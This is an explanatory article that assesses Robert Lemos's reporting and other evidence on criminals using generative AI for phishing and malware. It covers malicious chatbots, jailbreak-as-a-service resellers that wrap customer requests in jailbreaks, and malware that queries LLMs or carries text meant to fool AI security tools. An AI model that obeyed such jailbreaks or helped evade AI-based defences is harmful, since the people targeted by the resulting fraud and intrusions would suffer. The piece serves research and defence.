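# Robert Lemos's reporting on attackers' use of generative AI for phishing and malware

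## Who Robert Lemos is and what his reports rest on

Robert Lemos is a technology journalist who covers computer security and cybercrime. He is a contributing writer at Dark Reading, a trade news site for security researchers, heads of security and other specialists. Some of his work since 2023 covers attackers' use of generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or sound on request. Most of that coverage concerns large language models (LLMs), which produce text and code and include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

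LLMs are useful to criminals, as they are to office workers, mostly because they write fluently, quickly and in many languages. This helps with phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, or into running harmful software (malware). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. In business email compromise, a related scam, the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. LLMs can also write malware, and model-querying malware sends requests to an LLM while it runs and acts on the answers.

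The large AI companies train their models to refuse to help with phishing and malware. Attackers therefore look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model answers them anyway, or they pay for a malicious chatbot whose seller promises it will refuse nothing. One such chatbot, WormGPT, surfaced in July 2023.

Lemos is a former research engineer. His biography at Dark Reading lists work for more than two dozen publications, among them CNET News.com, MIT's Technology Review, Popular Science and Wired News, and five journalism awards. One of these, for online deadline reporting in 2003, recognised his coverage of the Blaster worm, a program that spread by itself between Windows computers. According to TechTarget, he has reported on security and cybercrime for more than 20 years, and according to SC Media, he has worked in technology journalism for more than 25. He has also used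 the programming languages Python and R to analyse data on the shortage of security workers and yearly trends in software vulnerabilities. His two Dark Reading articles on AI, however, report what other people measured or believed and contain no counts of his own, so their value depends a good deal on who those people were.

### His articles on AI as a threat

Three pieces under his byline bear on the subject:

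- Probably mid-2023: "How AI could inflame one of the costliest cyber scams", for README, a publication on the website of the security company Synack. Lemos reports that deepfakes, stolen email addresses and identity fraud are driving growth in business email compromise.
- 24 January 2024: Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024). Lemos reports two attempts to catalogue the security risks of AI models.
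- About March 2024: Dark Reading's *Cybercriminals Weigh Options for Using LLMs*, with the subtitle "Buy, Build, or Break?". Lemos reports the ways in which attackers can get an LLM to work for them.

Two of those dates are estimates. In README's list of his work, the piece on scams appears between one about that spring's RSA security conference and one about the 2023 MOVEit breaches. The third article refers to a warning "in February" as recent, and NewPush's summary of the article, *Cybercriminals Weigh Options for Using LLMs* (2024), had appeared by April.

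Other Dark Reading reporters cover the same beat and wrote two of the site's early articles on malicious chatbots. Nathan Eddy wrote *WormGPT Cybercrime Tool Heralds an Era of AI Malware vs. AI Defenses*, and Elizabeth Montalbano covered a rival product in *‘FraudGPT’ Malicious Chatbot Now for Sale on Dark Web*.

Lemos begins *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* by saying that every LLM contains a black box. Customers seldom know how a provider collected and cleaned its training data, and he reports that developers check the data only shallowly because there is so much of it. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group co-founded by Gary McGraw, had just listed 81 risks in LLMs and tied 23 of them to this opacity. McGraw wanted regulators to hold model makers responsible for those risks and leave users alone.

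Earlier that month the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. It separates predictive models from generative ones and adds a category of attack for generative models, called abuse, which includes planting instructions in text that a model reads. NIST also counted more than 5,000 papers on such attacks in two years, compared with fewer than 3,500 from 2011 to 2020. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the NIST document, told Lemos that practically all the available protections were "limited and incomplete", and he expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other for some time.

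Nearly all of the article concerns attacks on AI systems, and little of it covers criminals who use AI against others, so one of its sentences is easy to misread. Lemos himself writes that attackers can mostly reach their goals more easily with a traditional cyberattack than by targeting AI. He means that someone who wants to trick a model or steal from it has simpler routes than attacking the model itself. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, the president of the security company Protect AI, described one such route to him, in which an attacker finds a company's AI engineers on LinkedIn, poses as someone else and deceives them. Spear phishing relies on the same kind of deception, and a chatbot that writes convincing messages makes it easier, though neither man makes that connection.

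### His judgement and his sources' views

"Buy, Build, or Break?" deals much more directly with phishing and malware. Lemos writes that attackers can bypass a mainstream model's guardrails (the limits its maker puts on its answers), train their own model, or take an uncensored one from an open-source repository or the Dark Web. He credits nobody else with this three-way division, which organises the whole article.

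Lemos also gives his own assessment of Dark Gemini, an underground service that probably rewrote its users' requests so that a legitimate LLM would answer them. He writes that it had not attracted much attention and that many security professionals were unimpressed. He adds that even such a simple trick could supply the writing and translation that make phishing more effective. Lemos himself predicts that unrestricted models will "likely" lead to more serious threats.

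The doubts about malware come from Dov Lerner of the threat-intelligence firm Cybersixgill, who told Lemos that malware has to evade defences to be useful and that he did not think AI could write such programs "right now". It would be wrong to quote this as Lemos's own view or to apply it to the models of 2026, since Lerner was talking about those of early 2024. Dylan Davis of Recorded Future, another intelligence firm, argued that unrestricted models are worrying because they are easy to get and set up, keep improving, and are already much better than most of what is sold on the Dark Web.

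Some sentences are hard to attribute. Lemos writes without quotation marks that defending against criminals who build their own models is "nearly impossible". In the next sentence, he cites Alex Cox, of the password-manager company LastPass, as advising that defenders must adapt as attackers gain new abilities. The first sentence could be Lemos's own conclusion or a paraphrase of Cox. Headlines also need care, because editors at news sites often write them. In the line under this one, home-built platforms and open-source models are "a greater threat", without the "likely" in Lemos's text.

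Lemos also exercises judgement in choosing his sources. In January two of the three people he quoted came from a research institute and a government agency. In "Buy, Build, or Break?" all three work for companies that sell security products or intelligence. The subject partly explains this, since the companies that monitor criminals are the ones with something to report about them. Still, an article that quotes several people can depend on only one kind of source.

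### What the evidence can show

Much of what journalists know about attackers' use of AI comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which security and AI companies describe what they saw attackers do. These reports draw on criminal forums, AI companies' records of accounts they banned, and security firms' customers and investigations. The rest comes from controlled experiments, and each of these sources has different gaps.

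An advert on a criminal forum is good evidence that somebody is offering a tool, at what price and with what promises, but poor evidence that the tool works or that anyone uses it. For example, Montalbano reported more than 3,000 sales of FraudGPT but attributed the number to the seller. Discussions among buyers are more informative, especially in large numbers. After the publicity about WormGPT and FraudGPT, the security company Sophos examined forum discussions and found many criminals sceptical (*Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*). Researchers from Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde later used CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums. According to the University of Edinburgh, they found that most cybercriminals lacked the skills or resources to innovate with AI, and that the technology worked best for hiding patterns that defenders look for and for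 running social media bots that harass women and earn money from fraud.

That collection is large, so it is unlikely to reflect only a few vocal people. But it covers only people who discuss their work on forums. State-backed groups (hacking teams that work for or with a government) and criminals with methods worth keeping secret have little reason to do so.

**AI companies' records** cover some of the people whom forums miss. When a company bans an account for misuse, it can read the user's requests and the model's answers. Such records let Anthropic state, as Quartz reported, that Chinese hackers had automated 80–90% of a campaign with its coding tool, Claude Code. Outsiders don't have these records, so readers must take such figures largely on trust. The company also decides which cases to publish, and it may never learn what happened to an email or piece of code after a user copied it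 out of the chat.

A larger gap in the evidence is opening as attackers move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without leaving a record at an AI company. By July 2026, these models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading commercial models, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). A fall in banned accounts could therefore mean that misuse has declined or that it has moved to models AI companies can't monitor.

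Outsiders sometimes see the same material. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected logs of attackers' requests from the attackers' own machines, which were running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Biasini (2026) analysed them in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* This evidence is unusually direct and does not depend on an AI company's willingness to publish. However, the logs do not show how typical those attackers were, and like the companies' own records, they concern AI that runs in the cloud.

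**Customers and investigations.** Security firms see attacks on real victims, which forums and chat logs may not show, but they have difficulty establishing what role AI played. Investigators have to infer from the style of malware whether AI wrote it. In a case covered in Dark Reading's *GenAI Writes Malicious Code to Spread AsyncRAT*, the clues were the structure of the scripts, their comments and the names of their functions and variables. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a tidy human programmer could write similar code.

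Sophos also found many wrong labels when it re-examined the 86 customer cases it had tagged for AI involvement between July 2025 and June 2026. Only 34 had been tagged correctly. In nearly all of those, attackers used AI as bait, building fake versions of AI websites or software to infect people who wanted the real ones. A headline count of "AI cases" would have given a different impression.

Collections of malware samples have a related weakness. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, found that about 97% of the AI-enabled samples it examined existed only in sandboxes, which are sealed test environments, and on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. Some samples come from researchers. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts that the security firm ESET at first mistook PromptLock, a laboratory prototype from New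 York University, for an active threat.

Phishing raises a similar problem. Investigators can often establish initial access, the way an intruder first got into a network, but that does not tell them who or what wrote the email. daily.dev's *AI Phishing Is No. 1 With a Bullet for Cyberattackers*, a summary of a Dark Reading article, says AI phishing is now the main way intruders get in, a claim that rests on a count of initial access methods.

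Only a controlled experiment can isolate what AI adds. Researchers send AI-written messages to some people and a different kind to others, then compare click-through rates, the share of each group who click the link. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a paper of this type, found both a threat in automated phishing and some promise in AI-powered defences. The result of any such comparison depends heavily on the other message, because AI will look very effective next to a carelessly written email. These experiments also don't measure how many criminals use the same methods as the researchers.

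A demonstration is even weaker evidence, although news stories often don't make the distinction. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminal AI tool WormGPT produces ‘unsettling’ results* reported that Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker working with the email-security company SlashNext, had WormGPT write a fraudulent email and called the result "remarkably persuasive". This was one expert's opinion of a sample, unsupported by a click-through rate.

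### Who sells the defences

SlashNext, Sophos, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and ESET all sell protection against the attacks they describe. AI companies have a different stake, since a misuse report makes them look vigilant and their product look powerful. The universities and NIST sell neither security products nor AI products.

Sometimes the sales pitch is obvious. SlashNext's chief executive, Patrick Harr, told Dark Reading that companies would have to "integrate AI to fight AI", in the same article that reported his firm's findings on WormGPT. Kaseya, which sells a suite of security products, announced that AI-generated phishing had become the norm in 2025, citing other people's research, including a figure that 83% of phishing emails contain AI content. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* repeated the numbers, leaving its readers two steps removed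 from the original research.

Trade publishers are part of this economy. Informa TechTarget owns both Dark Reading and its sister site Cybersecurity Dive, which ran a sponsored article in November 2026 by the president of the intelligence firm Intel 471. *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack* (DeBolt, 2026) urged security leaders to ask where AI changes the cost, speed or scale of an intrusion. The question is sensible, but Intel 471 makes money by helping clients answer it.

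Vendors can also have a commercial interest in playing down the threat. In the same month, Selena Larson, a researcher at the email-security company Proofpoint, said that reliance on AI had led attackers to make many mistakes and that she saw little evidence of greater sophistication (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). Unit 42 played down AI-enabled malware while noting that Palo Alto Networks products had blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. A vendor can profit from fear that old defences no longer work, but also from reassurance that the products it has already sold still do. Its tone is therefore a poor guide to its reliability. It is more useful to know what the firm counted and how it decided that AI was involved. Sophos's 52 discarded cases are persuasive largely because the company disclosed them.

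## Malicious chatbots, from WormGPT in 2023 to the market of 2026

Dark Reading's first two articles on malicious chatbots, both from July 2023, relied on research by security companies. SlashNext and Kelley had gained access to WormGPT, and Netenrich had found advertisements for FraudGPT. Lemos named both products in "Buy, Build, or Break?" about eight months later.

WormGPT's developer announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a long-running English-language forum, and released it in June. He promised quick answers, privacy and no censorship, and insisted that he had built his own system and not just jailbroken ChatGPT. He charged €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation, according to *Hype vs. Reality*, a study by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro. FraudGPT appeared on Telegram on 22 July at $200 a month or up to $1,700 a year. Montalbano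 reported that its seller offered undetectable malware, phishing pages, scam letters and hacking lessons.

Outsiders had tested very little of this. Kelley's fraudulent invoice email showed that WormGPT could write a convincing message. SlashNext's statement that WormGPT's training had focused on malware was harder to check, and Computer Weekly noted that nobody had fully confirmed it. The security company Trustwave acknowledged in *WormGPT and FraudGPT* that it had no copy of the chatbot to compare with the seller's screenshots and could not rule out a fake. SlashNext's chief executive, Harr, told Dark Reading that criminals could now launch such attacks "at scale at zero cost", although the tool his company had tested cost €100 a month.

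The evidence for FraudGPT was weaker still. Sancho and Ciancaglini found only promotional posts and the seller's demonstration videos. Netenrich itself knew of no attack that had used the product, according to Infosecurity Europe's *The Dark Side of Generative AI*. The seller's figure of 3,000 sales also looks doubtful. Sancho and Ciancaglini saw a Telegram channel advertise a still unnamed $90 AI service with "more than 3,000 successful users." Days later the same channel was offering FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT, so the figure may not refer to FraudGPT's customers.

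### Three ways to build one

A seller of unrestricted chatbots needs a model that doesn't refuse requests. The seller can fine-tune an open-weight model by training it further on malware code, scam letters and similar material, but this takes data, computing time and expertise. Sancho and Ciancaglini estimated that even a dedicated team would need months to produce one such model, which is a good reason to doubt a seller who launches several at once.

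A seller can also skip the training and use an open model that has no safeguards, either because its makers never taught it to refuse or because someone later removed its refusals. The chatbot service Nytheon AI worked this way. SC Media reported that Cato Networks, a security company, had traced one of Nytheon's models to a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 altered for uncensored fiction and role-play. The seller still has to pay for the machines that run the model.

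The cheapest way to offer a malicious chatbot is to resell access to a commercial model. The seller sets up a web page or a Telegram bot, adds a jailbreak to each customer's request and forwards it to a model such as GPT-4. The AI company has already trained the model and runs it, so the seller pays only for usage, or nothing with a stolen account. *Back to the Hype* (Ciancaglini and Sancho, 2024) calls this "jailbreak-as-a-service". Customers get an anonymous connection and a jailbreak that the seller replaces whenever the AI company blocks the old one. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that BlackhatGPT, presented in its videos as a new criminal model, simply sent a jailbreak to OpenAI.

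Resellers depend on a supplier that wants to stop them. When OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024, three criminal services that relied on them stopped working.

### WormGPT after WormGPT

WormGPT's developer told the security journalist Brian Krebs that he had trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even in 2023. Nobody outside the project knows what data he used, but Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model on Hack Forums.

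In early August 2023 WormGPT's developers barred customers from using it for business email compromise and card fraud, and a day later they closed it, blaming media attention. In the closing announcement, which Sophos quoted, they called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could do as well with a well-known jailbreak. Some forum users complained that WormGPT had been a scam.

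Krebs identified the creator as Rafael Morais, who was never charged. Big Think reported that Morais later claimed more than 200 users had each paid upwards of €500, which would total at least €100,000. *Malla*, a 2024 Indiana University study by Lin, Cui and colleagues, traced a Bitcoin and an Ethereum address that WormGPT used and found $28,325 in payments. Morais may have had other addresses, but the known income is that of a small business. The last payment arrived five weeks after WormGPT closed. The researchers also paid for WormGPT but never received access.

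Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product was gone. In 2025, Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold as WormGPT (Greig, 2025, *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*). One ran on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI. Cato identified the models by jailbreaking the chatbots, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Both products consisted largely of instructions telling an existing model to ignore its safeguards. *Hacking as a Prompt* reported that another successor, WormGPT 4, cost $50 a month by late 2025.

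### What the Malla study bought and tested

Lin and colleagues made the most thorough test of the early malicious LLM applications, which they abbreviate to "Malla". They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to October 2023. After filtering with GPT-4 and checking by hand, they had 25 relevant listings for 14 services.

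The researchers obtained nine of these services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. They added 198 free chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where users can build chatbots on top of existing models, for a total of 207. They included a free chatbot only if it produced usable malicious material when given requests from the criminal sellers' advertisements.

Nearly all of these chatbots ran on commercial models. Of the 198 free chatbots, 174 ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and another 16 on Anthropic's Claude models. To identify the models behind the paid services, the researchers read source code and watched network traffic. Where that failed, they trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers. The table shows the seven services whose models they identified. An email counts as usable if it was readable and got past a spam filter.

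| Service | Price | Underlying model | Code that compiled | Usable phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 52% | 67% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% |
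| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |

More expensive chatbots were not reliably better. The underlying model does not explain the differences in quality either, since the best and worst code generators both used GPT-3.5. XXXGPT seldom returned any code, which suggests that its jailbreak often failed.

The researchers asked all nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system. They got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Some only printed a description of the flaw. The services did better with simpler requests. Two security professionals reviewed 30 malicious programs that had compiled and escaped detection, and judged 26 capable of harm, such as stealing browser cookies or deleting files. The researchers warn in their introduction that people with limited skills can now produce "complicated cyberattacks", but their tests support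 a more modest claim about basic malware.

The phishing emails did no better with human readers. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people genuine emails, AI-written phishing and phishing from before GPT-3.5. Participants recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing and 69% of the older kind. Most of the AI-written emails urgently demanded account details or money, which made readers suspicious. The prompts for these emails came from a handful of sellers' demonstrations, so a more careful criminal could probably have done better. The test also left out sender addresses and links.

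The nine services did not include WormGPT or FraudGPT, the two that made the subject famous, so the best study of malicious chatbots has no measurements of either. The researchers paid for FraudGPT too, and again received nothing.

### The sceptics' evidence

In 2023, Sophos examined whether criminals were interested in AI. It searched four forums and found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many of the AI posts shared jailbreaks that were already public or offered stolen ChatGPT accounts. One user who tried XXXGPT's demonstration found that it still refused to write malware. Sophos cautioned that its sample did not represent all criminals and that livelier discussions might be happening elsewhere.

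Trend Micro researchers Sancho and Ciancaglini reached a similar view from the sellers' side, arguing in 2023 that criminals had little need for a model of their own because ChatGPT already worked well enough. Eight months later they reported that criminals seemed to have given up training models. They reasoned that criminals adopt a new tool only if it pays better than the one they have, and training a model costs far more than jailbreaking somebody else's.

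The same researchers were less cautious about what ChatGPT could do for beginners, writing in 2023 that anyone without scruples could start creating malware without knowing how to code. But in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found from CrimeBB's forum posts that low-skilled criminals got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. Most of the benefit went to people who could already program. Beginners also valued the company of other hackers, which limits the appeal of a chatbot as a teacher. Hughes and colleagues concluded that earlier accounts had overstated the role of "Dark AI" and that criminals mostly adopted mainstream products.

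*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on another forum, the dark-web site Dread. Only 0.30% of the 373,024 posts and comments searched in nine fraud and hacking communities contained one of the study's AI terms. ChatGPT came up 375 times, while WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names came up 109 times in total. The researchers write that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge, but even in the hacking community the share was only about 1%. These counts don't measure use, because a post mocking WormGPT counts as much as one from a satisfied customer, and people can use AI without mentioning it.

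### The market in 2026

Criminals now talk about AI much more than they did in 2023, when Sophos found little interest in it. Sophos's *AI in the underground* describes it as a prominent topic. Sellers offer shared or brokered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and since January 2026 more criminals have advertised for specialists who can write effective prompts. Doubts about AI persist, and some malware writers worry about losing work to it. Sophos did not test the AI tools it found on sale.

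*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, describes a market of jailbreak services, Telegram bots, collections of ready-made prompts, open models and stolen AI accounts. Most sellers have no model of their own. Rapid7 found that many brands disappear quickly or deceive their customers, and that "WormGPT" has become a generic name for unrestricted AI. A stolen business account can be worth more than a criminal chatbot because it gives access to a strong model at the victim's expense, and sometimes to confidential files.

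Buyers range from novices to professionals. At the bottom of the market, people use free tools or stolen accounts to write phishing messages and scam scripts. Subscriptions are common in the middle, and professional systems at the top can cost thousands of dollars. Rapid7 says most FraudGPT buyers use it to organise fraud rather than to write complex malware. This is plausible, but the company gives no sales figures or customer records to support it.

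Some services, such as Kriminal.ai, advertise to criminals on the open web. Kriminal.ai has five price levels and a cryptocurrency checkout. It is marketed as having no filters, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reported that researchers at ThreatDown had found that it relied on rented access to commercial AI, with its main abilities tied to Grok.

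Capable open-weight models could weaken this business. A criminal who runs one himself doesn't need an account that an AI company can ban or a jailbreak that it can block, and the model keeps working even if its maker withdraws it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned uncensored open models. Twenty promoted finished applications, but in the others skilled users explained how to build one at home instead of paying for a criminal chatbot.

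In July 2026, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models demanded considerable expertise and computing power. The logs collected by Talos also show hackers of all skill levels using mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), but they cover only AI in the cloud.

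### Which early reports held up

The reports of July 2023 were right that criminals would pay for chatbots without restrictions and that these would produce fluent scam messages, but they overemphasized specially trained criminal models. Dark Reading later published a guest commentary, *Beyond the Hype* (Darnell, 2024), that in effect corrected this. Darnell, who worked for the security company Perception Point, had examined how WormGPT tools worked and wrote that most were uncensored GPT models with some added instructions.

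Lemos's article has a mixed record. He wrote that chatbots trained on Dark Web content had "proliferated", and named FraudGPT, WormGPT and DarkBART. That now looks wrong. WormGPT may have had such training, but nobody has produced good evidence that FraudGPT did. He was more cautious about Dark Gemini, and his guess that it was a front for a legitimate model also fits much of the later market. His forecast that unrestricted models would be the more serious threat is still unsettled. They have become much more capable since 2024, but most of the attackers researchers can observe still use commercial models.

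## AI-written malware and state-backed groups, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, Lerner told Lemos that he doubted AI could write malware able to evade defences. Dark Reading later published three more articles on the subject, none known to be by Lemos. Montalbano wrote the first, in 2024, about reportedly AI-written scripts that spread a program called AsyncRAT. "How Malware Authors Are Incorporating LLMs to Evade Detection" followed in November 2025, and "Hackers Use AI for Exploit Development, Attack Automation" in May 2026.

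### The first misuse reports

On 14 February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described how five state-backed groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia, had used OpenAI's models. Most of the activity that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes resembles office work, such as translating, looking things up, finding coding errors and writing simple scripts, though the groups also drafted some phishing content.

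Microsoft said Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence, used AI to research satellite communications and radar. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm asked for help disabling antivirus software and writing code that would escape detection. One of the Chinese groups, Salmon Typhoon, asked for code that looked malicious, and the model refused. Microsoft called AI "another productivity tool" for attackers and had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored.

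Based on earlier tests with outside experts, OpenAI said that GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" and that the groups' activity was consistent with this. The companies closed the accounts.

The headline of Dark Reading's *Microsoft, OpenAI* (2024) described nation-states as "weaponizing AI", but the article was much less alarming. Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni said that groups good enough for Microsoft to track could probably write malware already, so using AI to write it faster made little visible difference. He expected them to benefit more from using AI to translate malware into programming languages they didn't know. He also acknowledged that a group with a truly new method might have escaped notice.

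### Recognising AI-written code

The AsyncRAT case began in June 2024 with a suspicious email whose French attachment posed as an invoice. Researchers at HP Wolf Security traced it to a series of scripts that installed AsyncRAT, a freely available program for controlling someone else's computer. They concluded that AI had helped write the scripts. AsyncRAT itself already existed, so the attackers used AI only to help deliver it.

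Malware authors usually scramble their code to slow down anyone who studies it. Dark Reading reported that this attacker left the scripts readable, with comments explaining what each line did, even for simple functions.

Researchers found other signs of AI-written code in later cases. Microsoft found that malware from a North Korean group it calls Coral Sleet used emojis to mark success and failure, and contained chatty remarks about what the code would do "for now". SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from a break-in that June. The script's title ended in "FULLY FIXED", it still contained a placeholder server name, and it tried several methods for the same job.

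These habits are common in LLM output because models learn from tutorials and other code written to teach. But a beginner who copies from those tutorials may leave the same traces, and a careful attacker can quickly delete the comments and emojis. A count based on these clues will therefore include some people who didn't use AI and miss many who did, especially the competent ones.

In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group used the same kind of reasoning to report the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let criminals get around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. They still needed a valid username and password.

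Google did not think the criminals had used its Gemini model, so it had no chat records to confirm its suspicion that they had used an LLM. It relied on the script's textbook style, its many explanatory comments and an invented severity score for the flaw. The score is better evidence than the comments, since LLMs often make up such details and a criminal has little reason to. Google also cited the flaw itself, an exception in the program's logic that contradicted the program's own security check. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe inputs and tend to miss such mistakes, while LLMs can find them by inferring what the programmer meant. Human reviewers can do this too, so the argument adds only a little support for Google's "high confidence".

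The criminals had planned to attack many victims at once, but mistakes in how they implemented the exploit probably interfered with the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google also warned the software's maker, which issued a fix. Google thought its discovery might have prevented the attack, and it reported no victims. AI had probably helped the criminals find and exploit an unknown flaw, a considerable advance on the scripts of 2024.

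AI-written code also varies a lot in quality. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found that some AI-assisted malware was ready for use and some was clumsy, incomplete or based on things the model had made up. It also saw malware authors use LLMs to turn broken prototypes into usable malware faster than they could have alone.

### Malware that queries a model

Unlike ordinary malware, which carries its instructions with it, model-querying malware gets at least some of them from an LLM, usually over the internet with an access key for the service. An LLM can answer the same request in different ways, so the code may change from one run to the next.

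This is a problem for antivirus software that relies on signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known malware. If the code changes enough, the pattern no longer matches, even if the program behaves the same. *Detecting vibe-coded malware*, a 2026 paper, points out that signatures work largely because attackers reuse components. With AI, they can write new ones from scratch. An attacker who does this beforehand can defeat a signature without using malware that contacts a model during the attack.

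Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, listed five malicious programs with unusual uses of AI:

| Program | Purpose | Use of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy | Has Gemini rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Ransomware (locks files for payment) | Has an LLM write scripts as it runs | Experimental |
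| PROMPTSTEAL | Steals documents | Gets its commands from an LLM | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' access keys | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to find more secrets | Used in attacks |
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control | Contains text meant to get past AI-based security tools | Used in attacks |

PROMPTFLUX best fits the phrase "evade detection" in Dark Reading's headline, but Google had not seen it used in an attack. In one version, the developer had switched off the function that updated the program. Another version was meant to rewrite itself every hour. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network, and disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

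A Russian group known as APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in 2025. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation. The program posed as an image generator while it requested commands from an LLM for collecting details of the computer and copying office documents. It ran whatever came back and sent the results to the attackers. Any competent programmer could have written these routine tasks into the malware, so the LLM gave APT28 a new way to produce commands more than a new ability. Still, this was a change from less than two years earlier, when the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, which overlaps with APT28, was asking ChatGPT about radar.

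Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that Google's analysts considered both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL "pretty nascent". John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Assured Intelligence (2025) that most of the activity was experimental but no longer hypothetical. Dark Reading's article seems to have been similarly cautious. A summary by Thailand's cyber-emergency team, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Begin Using LLM Models to Develop “Intelligent Malware”* (2025), says that many of the programs were prototypes and that the technique was not yet widespread.

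New York University researchers led by the doctoral student Md Raz built PromptLock to demonstrate that an LLM could run a ransomware attack. The program could search, steal and encrypt files on Windows and Linux. ESET correctly described what it could do but at first mistook it for an active threat rather than a research project. NYU Tandon later presented Google's findings as confirmation that attackers were building similar malware. The findings support that claim for malware that queries a model, but the only ransomware Google listed was PromptLock.

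Malware that needs an outside AI service is vulnerable because the AI company can cancel its access key, and a business can block or monitor connections to AI services. The malware also has to contain its key and its written requests to the AI, so defenders can search for both. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne, recommends searching for them as a practical way to find such programs when signatures fail.

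Attackers have ways to reduce the risk. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, and Akamai, an internet-services company, warns that requests to an LLM can blend in with a business's normal traffic. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that Google described in May 2026, sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen and received instructions on where to tap or swipe. Its operators could replace its Gemini keys remotely. By September, researchers had found CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before its next action and can keep running without one of them, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

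Malware that uses an open-weight model can still depend on an outside service. PROMPTSTEAL used the open-weight model Qwen through the website Hugging Face, which could cut off its access.

### Whether AI helps malware escape detection

The best-known evidence against the headlines comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Its researchers collected 405 files that involved AI, if only in name, then looked for them on customers' computers and found 12. Most of the others were demonstrations, tests by security teams or ordinary malware with AI branding. Some of the demonstration ransomware directed payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money.

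Even the total of 12 overstates AI's role. Eight of the files on Unit 42's list (seven in the study's text) are versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably had help from an LLM. The most widespread file, which appeared at more than 50 organisations, was a fake recipe app that Unit 42 classed as AI-themed bait. Unit 42 included another because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures.

Unit 42's products raised alerts on all 12, and Unit 42 concluded that the AI part "does not evade detection" because it changes how people write malware without changing how the malware behaves.

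Unit 42 searched for exact copies of known files by matching their digital fingerprints. Malware that an attacker generates for a single victim has a new fingerprint, so the search would miss the programs most likely to defeat signatures. The customer data also ended in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. The 97% figure is good evidence that public collections exaggerate the threat, but it is of little use for judging the malware of 2026.

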